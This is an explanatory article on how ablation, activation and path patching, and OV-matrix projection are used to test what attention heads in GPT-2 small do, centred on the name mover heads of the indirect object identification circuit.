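# Ablation, activation patching and OV-matrix projection as tests of what an attention head does

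## Attention heads and the claim that one of them moves names

A transformer language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its layers contain attention heads, small units that work in parallel and carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Training, rather than a designer, determines what each head does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the trained weights compute, and they often give a head a label such as "copies names" or "looks at the previous token". Most such labels are based on three tests. In ablation, researchers remove a head's output and measure what the model loses. In activation patching, they replace that output with the same head's output on a different prompt. In OV-matrix projection (the letters stand for "output" and "value"), they multiply out part of the head's weights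 to see which tokens the head would promote.

The best-studied label of this kind is "name mover", which Wang, Variengien and colleagues gave to three heads of GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). OpenAI released the model in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads each, which makes it small enough for researchers to run every test on every head. L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting both from zero; many papers write this as 9.9.

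### What a head adds to the residual stream

At each position in the prompt, the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of its starting value and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. A layer of GPT-2 consists of its attention heads followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network that treats each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions, so information about "Mary" at the start of a sentence can reach the end only through them.

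A head's work has two parts. The first fixes where it looks. Let $X$ be the $N \times 768$ matrix of stream vectors for a prompt of $N$ tokens, after the layer normalisation that rescales each vector before the heads read it. The head computes an attention pattern

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\,W_{QK}\,X^{T}}{\sqrt{64}}\right),$$

where $W_{QK}$ (for "query" and "key") is a $768 \times 768$ matrix. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Each row sums to one, and a mask sets the entries for later positions to zero. The second part fixes what the head carries from the places it looks at:

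$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O .$$

Here $x_j$ is row $j$ of $X$, $W_V$ is $768 \times 64$ and $W_O$ is $64 \times 768$, so their product $W_{OV}$ is $768 \times 768$ but has rank at most 64. A head can therefore pass on only a small part of what the stream holds. The formula omits GPT-2's bias terms. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts separate cleanly. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the output is a linear function of the vectors the head reads, and a head that puts all its attention on "Mary" writes $x_{\text{Mary}} W_{OV}$ regardless of why it attends there.

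The outputs of a layer's heads add together, though the usual code for attention makes this less obvious. The code stacks the twelve heads' 64-number results into one vector of 768 and multiplies it by a single $768 \times 768$ output matrix. Splitting that matrix into twelve blocks of 64 rows shows that the product is a sum of twelve smaller products, one for each head. Ablation and patching of single heads both rely on this, because an experimenter can delete or swap one head's term without changing the other eleven.

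After the last layer, the stream at the final position is a sum of 157 vectors: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs,

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{11}\sum_{k=0}^{11} h^{\ell,k} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{11} m^{\ell}.$$

After one more layer normalisation, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, of size $768 \times 50{,}257$, turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities. In GPT-2 the unembedding is the transpose of the embedding (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*), so the model uses the same learned vector to embed "Mary" and to compute its logit.

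The final normalisation complicates the sum a little, because it divides by a number $\sigma$ that depends on the whole stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that the logits become a plain sum of contributions once $\sigma$ keeps the value it took in the actual run. Their model used a simpler normalisation than GPT-2's, which also subtracts the mean, but that extra step is itself linear and does no harm. A head's own contribution to the preference for "Mary" over "John" is then

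$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\; h \cdot \left(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}\right),$$

with $u$ standing for a column of $W_U$ that has absorbed the normalisation's fixed linear steps. What this expression leaves out is everything that later layers do in response to $h$, and much of the difficulty in testing heads comes from there.

### The indirect object task and its matched prompts

Wang and colleagues studied the heads on one narrow task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They generated the prompts from 15 templates, filling the gaps with first names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects, each a single token long. The two names appear in either order, so a model cannot succeed by always picking the first name.

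Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Because logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a shared constant, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The probability of the correct name averaged only 49%, because the sentence can also continue with other words. Taking the difference cancels anything that raises both logits equally. This isolates the choice between the names, but it also means that a head that only signals "a name comes next" would score zero. *ObserverBench* (2026), for instance, defines the effect of an ablation as the logit difference of the intact run minus that of the ablated run, so a positive number means that the ablated heads had been increasing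 the logit difference.

Both ablation and patching need a replacement for a head's normal output. Wang and colleagues built a second set of prompts, p_ABC, from the same templates as the IOI prompts but with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name repeats and there is no single right answer. For ablation, they replaced a head's output with its average over these prompts, computed separately for each template so that each position kept its grammatical role. An average over the IOI prompts would have removed too little, because every IOI prompt contains a repeated name and the average would keep that information.

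The choice of counterfactual prompt determines what a test can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, and they list several ways of altering an IOI sentence that isolate different things. Changing which of the two names repeats traces the value and position of the indirect object, while p_ABC-style replacement also reveals the components that detect the repetition. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked all 144 heads by how much the logit difference fell when they patched each one. L5H5, a head that helps detect the repeated name, came second with p_ABC prompts but would have fallen outside the top 26 with prompts that only swap the two names.

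### The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed

"Interpretability in the Wild" attributes a three-step algorithm to the model: find the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The paper traces backwards from the logits by patching and assigns 26 heads, in seven classes, to this algorithm. These heads form a circuit, a set of components that carries out a behaviour. One class is called "S-Inhibition", where "S" stands for the subject of the last clause, here "John".

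| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Give a similar signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
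| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" from the final position and promote it |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Suppress the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Promote "Mary" mainly once the name movers are gone |

### Four predictions in one label

Calling L9H9 a name mover implies at least four predictions. On IOI prompts, L9H9 should attend from the final position to the indirect object. It should copy whatever it attends to. Its output should change what the model predicts. It should also behave this way on other text, since otherwise the label describes only what the head does on 15 templates. Some of these predictions can hold while others fail. A head might copy names perfectly but never attend to one, or attend to "Mary" and write only the information that the person is probably a woman.

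The prediction about attention can be checked without any of the three tests, by running the model and reading the attention pattern $A$. Wang and colleagues found that the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. Taken alone, this observation is weak evidence that the heads move names, since $W_{OV}$ might send very little of the attended vector towards the logits. Finding out why a head attends there requires intervening on the earlier heads that shape its attention.

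The OV projection tests whether a head copies the token it attends to. It multiplies the vector for "Mary" by $W_{OV}$ and then by $W_U$, and checks whether "Mary" ranks near the top of the 50,257 scores. Wang and colleagues summarize the results over many names as a "copy score". The procedure does not alter a run of the model, and some versions do not run the model at all. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) uses only the weights to compute the matrix $M = E\,W_{OV}\,U$, where $E$ and $U$ are the embedding and unembedding. The row of $M$ for "Mary" gives the head's output, as scores over the vocabulary, if it attended only to the embedding of "Mary". The row does not depend on how often the head attends to names or on whether later layers use or cancel its output. The projection therefore supports a claim about what the head would write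 if it attended to a name, but cannot by itself support a causal claim about the model.

Elhelo and Geva therefore ran a separate experiment to test for a causal effect. In one model, they set to zero the outputs of the heads that scored highest for copying names, and accuracy on prompts that require name copying fell from 1.00 to 0.24. Accuracy stayed at 1.00 when they removed randomly chosen heads instead. The ablation showed that the model depended on the heads they had identified from its weights, which the weights alone had not shown.

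An ablation or patching result holds only for the prompts that produced it, so learning what a head does on other text means repeating the test there. The OV projection doesn't depend on a prompt, but it tests only copying and can't show where the head attends in a news story or a piece of code. Two results provide some evidence from other text. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once, and found that most of the name movers and their backups also pushed towards the correct next token. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that L9H9 matters in a different task, completing three-letter acronyms. They used 800 invented phrases like "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ)" and patched in activations from prompts with one word changed. Four heads mattered for all three letters: L8H11, L9H9, L10H10 and L11H4. The researchers call them "letter movers" because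 they attend to the capital letter of the relevant word and promote it. L10H10 is also a backup name mover in the IOI circuit.

These findings support the prediction that L9H9 continues to copy outside the IOI templates, but they also show that it can copy things other than names. Elhelo and Geva report more broadly that heads often implement several operations, and that individual heads tend to implement more of them in smaller models. "Name mover" is therefore best taken as a description of L9H9's role in one task.

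### What it means for a head to change the prediction

Ablation and activation patching test the remaining prediction by changing the running model and measuring the result. But the phrase "changes the prediction" is ambiguous in two ways that matter for every number these tests produce.

The claim that a head moves names may mean that the model needs the head, or that the head is enough. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the direction of patching determines which of these is tested. Noising puts a counterfactual activation into the original run, and if the behaviour breaks, the original activation was necessary. Denoising puts an original activation into the counterfactual run, and if the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient. Neither result implies the other. L9H9, for example, can produce a large part of the preference for "Mary", but the model depends on it very little.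 When Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored its original output in p_ABC runs, the logit difference rose by 2.575, more than for any other head. When they replaced its output in the original runs, the logit difference fell by only 0.294, which ranked L9H9 twelfth.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a standard for circuits: restoring the right activations should bring the behaviour back, ablation should abolish it, a simplified stand-in should preserve it, and the effect should hold on examples kept out of the analysis. This is reasonable for a whole circuit. Requiring each head to pass both the restoration and ablation tests is harder to justify, because a head may fail the ablation test while doing exactly what its label says if other heads can take over its work.

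Whether a head counts as sufficient also depends on how often patching it must change the model's answer. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) patched in head outputs at the last token from a prompt in which the other name repeats, and required the model to switch to that prompt's answer in more than 90% of cases. By this stricter measure, no single head of GPT-2 small is sufficient, including L9H9, and neither is any pair, but a set of three is. Finding one such set proves that three heads can suffice, whereas proving that no smaller set does requires checking all 144 heads and all 10,296 pairs. Five other models with the same architecture, trained on one recipe from different random seeds, each needed only two heads, so the number is a property of the particular trained network rather than of the task.

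The other ambiguity concerns the route by which a head acts. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the distinction between total and direct effects to language models from the statistics of clinical trials. It uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease as well. The drug's total effect includes what the aspirin does, while its direct effect is what remains if aspirin intake stays fixed.

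A head's total effect is the change in the logits when an experimenter replaces its output and lets everything downstream respond. Its direct effect is the change when the downstream heads keep their original outputs. An S-Inhibition head affects the answer mostly indirectly, by redirecting the name movers' attention, while a name mover contributes to the logits directly. McGrath and colleagues measure direct effects with every other component fixed, whereas the "path patching" of Wang and colleagues fixes the other heads but lets the MLPs respond, so their figures are not strictly interchangeable.

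McGrath and colleagues also showed that, with $\sigma$ fixed, the direct effect of setting a component's output to zero can be computed by passing its actual output through the unembedding, without altering the run. This resembles the OV projection, except that it uses the head's actual attention, whereas the projection assumes full attention to one token. The total effect requires a modified run, because it also depends on how later components react. They may amplify the loss or compensate for it, as the backup name movers do when the name movers are ablated. A head can therefore have a large direct effect and a small total one, so an ablation that barely changes the logit difference is poor evidence that the head contributed nothing.

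## Finding the name movers by patching in activations from other prompts

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by working backwards from the logits, and at each step they tested every head by patching. Their main tool, path patching, is a variant of activation patching that changes a head's influence only along chosen routes. They present it as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' causal mediation analysis.

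### Three runs and a normalised effect

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe ordinary activation patching as three runs of the model. The experimenter first runs the original prompt and stores the activations, then runs the counterfactual prompt to get a baseline. In the third run, the experimenter uses the counterfactual prompt again but replaces one head's output with its stored value from the original prompt. This procedure is called denoising, and the same procedure with the two prompts swapped is called noising.

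An example with invented numbers shows how to score the result. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the example sentence, in which John gives Mary a drink. On a counterfactual prompt in which Mary does the giving, it is −3.5. Denoising one head raises the −3.5 to −2.1. The gap between the two prompts is 7, so the normalised effect is

$$E_{\text{denoise}} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{original}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}} = \frac{-2.1 + 3.5}{3.5 + 3.5} = 0.2 .$$

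The head's original output restores a fifth of the gap. If noising the same head lowers the 3.5 to 2.8, then

$$E_{\text{noise}} = \frac{LD_{\text{original}} - LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{original}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}} = \frac{3.5 - 2.8}{7} = 0.1 .$$

The two scores need not agree, because the other heads are in different states in the two runs.

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it closed the whole gap. Scores can also fall outside this range. For example, a head that works against the correct answer gets a negative score. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which applies the denoising formula to models that read bar charts, does not clip scores outside this range. It also checks that the gap in the denominator is never close to zero, since the ratio would then be meaningless.

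Researchers usually report averages over many prompts, which can hide a lot of variation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Patching one route at a time

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the head, so it can't show how the head's influence reached the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases it can't distinguish. Head A may affect the output only through head B, or A may act on the output directly while B reads A's signal and amplifies or partly cancels it. In both cases, patching either head changes the output. Path patching can separate them because it changes only what one chosen receiver gets from A.

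The experimenter picks a sender, which is the head under test, and a receiver. The receiver is either the residual stream after the last layer or the query, key or value input of some later heads. Wang and colleagues paired each IOI prompt with its p_ABC version. To test whether L9H9 acts directly on the logits, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the p_ABC prompt and on the IOI prompt, and store every head's output in both runs.
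2. Prepare another run on the IOI prompt. Set L9H9's output to its p_ABC value and freeze all other heads at their stored IOI outputs.
3. Carry out this run, letting the MLPs and layer normalisations recompute as usual.
4. Save what arrives at the receiver, here the final residual stream.
5. Run the IOI prompt a last time with only the receiver set to the saved value. Let everything after it recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of the unmodified model.

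The freezing in step 2 makes the measurement direct, because some heads in layers 10 and 11, including most of the backup name movers, would otherwise react to the change in L9H9. With the final stream as receiver, step 5 only converts the saved vector into logits. If the receiver is instead a later head's query, that head computes a new attention pattern and the heads after it respond, so the result combines the sender's direct effect on the receiver with the receiver's total effect on the logits.

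Routes that pass through MLPs count as direct, because the MLPs recompute in step 3. A head could score highly because an MLP turns the head's output into a preference for "Mary", even if the head does not write that preference. Wang and colleagues did not work out what the MLPs do in this task. The model still performed well when they removed any single MLP other than the first, but failed when they removed all the MLPs after the first. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, later developed the procedure into a general formalism for claims about which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

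### Five heads that act directly on the logits

Wang and colleagues applied this test to all 144 heads at the last token, where the model makes its prediction, and averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Only a few heads in the last three layers had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads had been pushing the prediction toward the correct name. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised the logit difference, so these two had been pushing the prediction away from the correct name.

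A head with a large direct effect may not be copying names. It can raise the logit difference by promoting "Mary" or suppressing "John", in either case without attending to that name. The researchers therefore compared the three helpful heads' attention with their output. Across 500 prompts, the more attention a head paid to a name, the larger its output's projection onto that name's column of the unembedding matrix, with a correlation above 0.81. The comparison covered both names, so the heads also promoted "John" to the extent that they attended to it. It left out the final layer normalisation, but approximations that included it gave similar correlations.

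This result supports the label "name mover" better than the patching score does, because it connects the head's output to its attention. L10H7 and L11H10, the negative name movers, also attend to names but write in the opposite direction. The backup name movers did not stand out in the search, since the three main heads were intact.

### From the name movers' queries to the S-Inhibition heads

If the name movers copy whatever they attend to, the model's choice between the names depends on what directs their attention. Earlier heads can affect where a later head attends through its query or keys, and what it copies through its values. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because the name movers appeared to simply copy them. They also set aside the key at "Mary". That name comes early in the sentence, before either name has repeated, so its key probably holds little information about the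 task. This left the query at the last token.

"Interpretability in the Wild" repeated path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver. Patching any of the four S-Inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) along this path substantially lowered the logit difference. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". From the last token, the S-Inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John".

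Zhang and Nanda tested the same heads by denoising. Their counterfactual prompts replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. When they restored the four S-Inhibition heads' original activations, the normalised logit difference rose to 1.04, a full recovery, and the name movers' attention returned almost to its original pattern. For this pair of prompts, the four heads together are sufficient to switch the model's answer.

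Both experiments leave open whether a name mover's output has the same effect on the logits once the S-Inhibition heads have changed. In general, patching one head at a time can't settle this. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested it directly by combining two changes. Let $LD(a,b)$ be the logit difference when an S-Inhibition head has output $a$ and a name mover has output $b$, with primes marking replaced outputs. They measured

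$$\left[LD(a',b') - LD(a',b)\right] - \left[LD(a,b') - LD(a,b)\right],$$

which is zero if replacing the name mover's output has the same effect whichever output the S-Inhibition head has. In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met the researchers' criteria for a small change in all eight templates. This fits the view that an S-Inhibition head matters to a name mover by changing what it writes, and hardly affects how the rest of the model uses that output. However, Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory, because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The interaction may be just as small between heads that have no special connection.

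### Separating the repeated name from its position

The S-Inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" by passing on which name repeats (Wang and colleagues call this the token signal) or where that name first occurred (the position signal). In the example sentence, the token signal is "John" and the position signal is "the second of the two names". Ordinary IOI prompts always supply both signals together, so the researchers separated them by building counterfactual prompts in which one signal stays correct while the other changes.

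They ran the model on the original prompts but replaced the outputs of all four S-Inhibition heads with their outputs on one of six datasets. This time they used ordinary patching, so the rest of the model was recomputed. The later name movers and negative name movers depend on earlier ones, so freezing them would have removed part of the effect. The table shows each dataset's version of the example sentence, for which the right answer remains "Mary". The logit differences are averages over the dataset.

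| Prompt supplying the S-Inhibition outputs | Token signal | Position signal | Measured logit difference | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave | Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| When Alice and Bob …, Bob gave | Random | Original | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | Inverted | Original | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | Original | Inverted | −0.99 | −1.32 |
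| When Bob and Alice …, Bob gave | Random | Inverted | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The last column comes from the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to the results,

$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}} .$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for an inverted one. The fit's mean error is about 7% of the baseline logit difference. All six measured values lie above the fit, by 0.28 on average, so adding a constant of that size would remove most of the error. This offset suggests a slight bias toward "Mary" that is independent of both signals.

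The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. Inverting the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", while inverting the token signal alone only weakens its preference for "Mary". Inverting both makes the model favour "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, repeated the experiment on new prompts for a benchmark of interpretability methods and fitted their own linear model. When they looked for the whole heads that carry each signal, the best split was L7H3, L7H9 and L8H6 for position and L8H10 for identity. This split is rough. When they patched the heads according to it, the logit difference missed the linear model's prediction with a mean squared error of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity, or typically by more than 1.5 logits. Methods that could pick out directions within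 the heads did somewhat better, and their lowest errors were 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity.

It took longer to establish what "position" meant. Wang and colleagues guessed that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John". They patched in S-Inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer opening, which moved every name to a later position but kept this distance the same. The logit difference changed only from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal does not depend on absolute position. But the longer opening also kept the names in the same order, so the test could not distinguish distance from order.

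Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) made that distinction in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, many of which people can interpret. In layer 5, three such directions mattered for the task, and all three appeared to record whether a repeated name had stood before or after the word "and". To check this without autoencoders, the researchers replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from counterfactual prompts. These prompts had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name's place relative to "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting the same outputs to zero. When the counterfactual prompts changed only "and"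 to "alongside", it retained 43%. The signal therefore depends heavily on the word "and" and little on the distance between the two occurrences, although the model would not have retained 43% if the signal depended on that exact word alone.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit one step further back by path-patching into the S-Inhibition heads' values. They found duplicate token heads and, in layers 5 and 6, induction heads, both acting at the second "John". Patching these heads from prompts with an altered position signal produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves. Patching them from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8%. The position signal therefore comes mostly from these earlier heads, while the token signal must reach the S-Inhibition heads some other way.

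The counterfactual prompt limits what patching can detect, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts that differ in one narrow respect to find what a component tracks, and prompts that vary everything relevant to confirm a whole circuit. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the same approach to multiple-choice questions, with one set of counterfactuals that changes the symbol of the correct option and another that changes its content.

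### Noise or swapped words

The corruption method, the metric and the number of components patched at once can also change which heads a search finds. Zhang and Nanda were the first to study these choices systematically, in 2023. For corruption, they compared swapping words with adding large Gaussian noise to a word's embedding, a method from earlier work on factual recall. In the IOI prompts, they either replaced the second "John" with "Mary" or added noise to its embedding. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

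With probability as the metric, swapping detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-Inhibition heads. Noise detected two S-Inhibition heads and none of the name movers. It also made L0H10 appear harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this duplicate token head helps. Noise largely destroyed the head's usual attention from the second "John" to the first.

Noise also affected the name movers, which normally put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary" but in the noised runs put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Restoring the S-Inhibition heads' activations then recovered only 0.49 of the gap, compared with 1.04 when words were swapped instead. Zhang and Nanda concluded that noise probably pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommended swapping words wherever possible.

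Even so, swapping the second "John" missed two of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every combination of method and metric detected all three. So the choice of word to corrupt can matter as much as the method of corruption.

Newer studies support using matched prompts. Mueller and colleagues compared circuits found by patching in counterfactual activations with those found by patching in averages. They scored each method by how far its circuits' performance departed from the full model's across a range of circuit sizes, where 0 is best. For IOI in GPT-2 small, a fast approximation to patching scored 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with averages, while random circuits scored 0.75. But the evaluation itself used counterfactual activations, so the result is partly due to the choice of evaluation, as the researchers acknowledge.

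*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a circuit for memorised text that scored 0.95 on faithfulness with only 0.43% of the model's connections, where 1 means that it performs as well as the full model. The circuit scored poorly when zeros or averages replaced the activations from matched prompts, whether the researchers noised or denoised. It may explain the contrast between the matched prompts without accounting for the whole behaviour.

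The choice of counterfactual sometimes matters less. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of counterfactual for studying how ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, detects repeated segments. All four recovered the same core mechanism, and the choice mainly affected how many components a circuit needed.

### Logit difference or probability

Measuring the effect of patching by probability can miss heads that work against the right answer. After the swap, the probability of "Mary" averages 0.03, so restoring such a head can lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected only if the probability fell by at least about 0.027. Restoring L11H10 lowered it by only 0.022, so they missed that head. On p_ABC prompts, the original indirect object starts with a probability of about 0.0005, and they found neither negative name mover using probability. Using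 logit difference, they found both in both settings.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measured by probability, the same contribution from a head would look minor in one run and decisive in another. They still recommend computing several metrics, because logit difference can produce false positives. In a counterfactual run the model strongly favours the wrong name, so a patch that only damages the model may lower that name's logit and look like a recovery.

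Measures that record only the model's top answer lose even more information. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) shows this with the two S-Inhibition signals. Changing the token signal should never change the top answer, so a method that does nothing scores 100% on it. Changing the position signal does change the top answer, and doing nothing scores 33.3% there. Only the logit difference shows whether a method has found the token signal.

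*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports a similar case in another language model, OLMoE. After its S-Inhibition heads were ablated, the model still ranked the indirect object first on nearly every prompt, but the indirect object's lead over the subject shrank sharply. Measuring only accuracy would have missed these heads' role in the task.

### One layer or several

Some studies patch several neighbouring layers at once and assign the result to the middle one. Zhang and Nanda tested this practice in the larger GPT-2 XL with factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Meng and colleagues had earlier used Gaussian noise and windows of several layers to locate factual recall in the early and middle MLPs. Patching 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLPs together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times as high as adding up the effects of patching the same MLPs one at a time.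 Patching single layers gave only a weak peak. Corrupting the prompt with noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping words did.

Joint patching can legitimately produce a larger effect, because the layers may do something together that none of them does alone, or because the window may stop corrupted information from passing between them. But the score then applies to the whole window and does not locate the behaviour in its middle layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and turning to windows only if the individual effects are small. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* reports results for single layers and for windows of two and four. Likewise, the recovery of 1.04 is for the four S-Inhibition heads together, and measuring each head's effect would require patching it separately.

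## Reading what a head copies from its OV matrix

Patching showed that L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 make the model more likely to predict "Mary" on IOI prompts, but not whether these heads would copy other names they attended to. The OV projection tests this from the weights, by multiplying a token's embedding by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding.

### A table with a row and a column for every token

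Doing this for all tokens at once gives the matrix

$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,U ,$$

with one row and one column for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The entry $M_{st}$ is the amount by which the head raises the logit of token $t$ when it puts all its attention on token $s$. With a third of its attention on $s$, it adds a third of that amount. The diagonal entry $M_{ss}$ is the effect of a token on its own logit, so a head that copies tokens should have large positive numbers along the diagonal.

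Elhage and colleagues developed this analysis for models with a single attention layer and no MLPs. Apart from layer normalisation and biases, the table is exact in such a model, because the head reads only embeddings and its output goes straight to the logits. A token's row is also the same whichever position attends to it. In "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", the word after the gap affects only how much the head attends to "keep", so a head that makes both phrases more likely must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

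### Eigenvalues as a summary of copying

For GPT-2 the table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues. If a row vector $v$ satisfies $vM = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is a positive real number, then feeding in the mixture of tokens $v$ raises the logits of that same mixture. The mixture usually has positive and negative parts, such as plural and singular words. Each group raises the logits of its own members and lowers those of the other. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are mostly positive is probably copying something.

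The calculation takes little compute despite the size of the table, because $M$ has rank at most 64 and its non-zero eigenvalues are those of the $64 \times 64$ matrix $W_O\,U\,E\,W_V$. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 were copying heads by this measure, which agreed with their own inspection of the weights.

They also warn that positive eigenvalues do not prove that every token copies itself. A two-token table shows why:

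$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An OV matrix over a two-token vocabulary with diagonal entries $-1$ and $4$ can have eigenvalues 1 and 2. Both are positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not at right angles. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, here $-1 + 4 = 3$, so they describe copying only on average over the vocabulary.

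Positive eigenvalues can also come from copying something broader than a token. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. Such a head might respond to "Mary" by raising the logits of all female names, so it would not be a name mover. Elhage and colleagues suggest measuring copying more directly, using either the diagonal itself or how often a token is among the $k$ tokens whose logits it raises most. Setting $k$ above 1 allows for near-duplicates, since GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space or capital letter.

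### The copy score

Wang and colleagues applied a top-$k$ measure of this kind to names. Their procedure for one head is:

1. Run the model on a prompt and take the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply this vector by the head's OV matrix, which gives the head's output if it attended only to that position.
3. Apply the final layer normalisation and the unembedding to get a logit for every token. (The paper's text mentions these two operations in the opposite order, but the model normalises first.)
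4. Count a success if the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

The copy score is the share of successes over 1,000 samples. It was above 95% for all three name movers and below 20% for the average head. For the negative name movers, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, so a success means the name is among the five tokens the head suppresses most. These two heads scored 98%, against 12% for the average head. The test also works for tokens other than names, and researchers have since run it on L10H7 over the whole vocabulary.

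Five tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,257 would include the right name about once in 10,000 tries. An average score near 20% would therefore mean that many heads copy names to some extent, and a high score alone does not make a head unusual.

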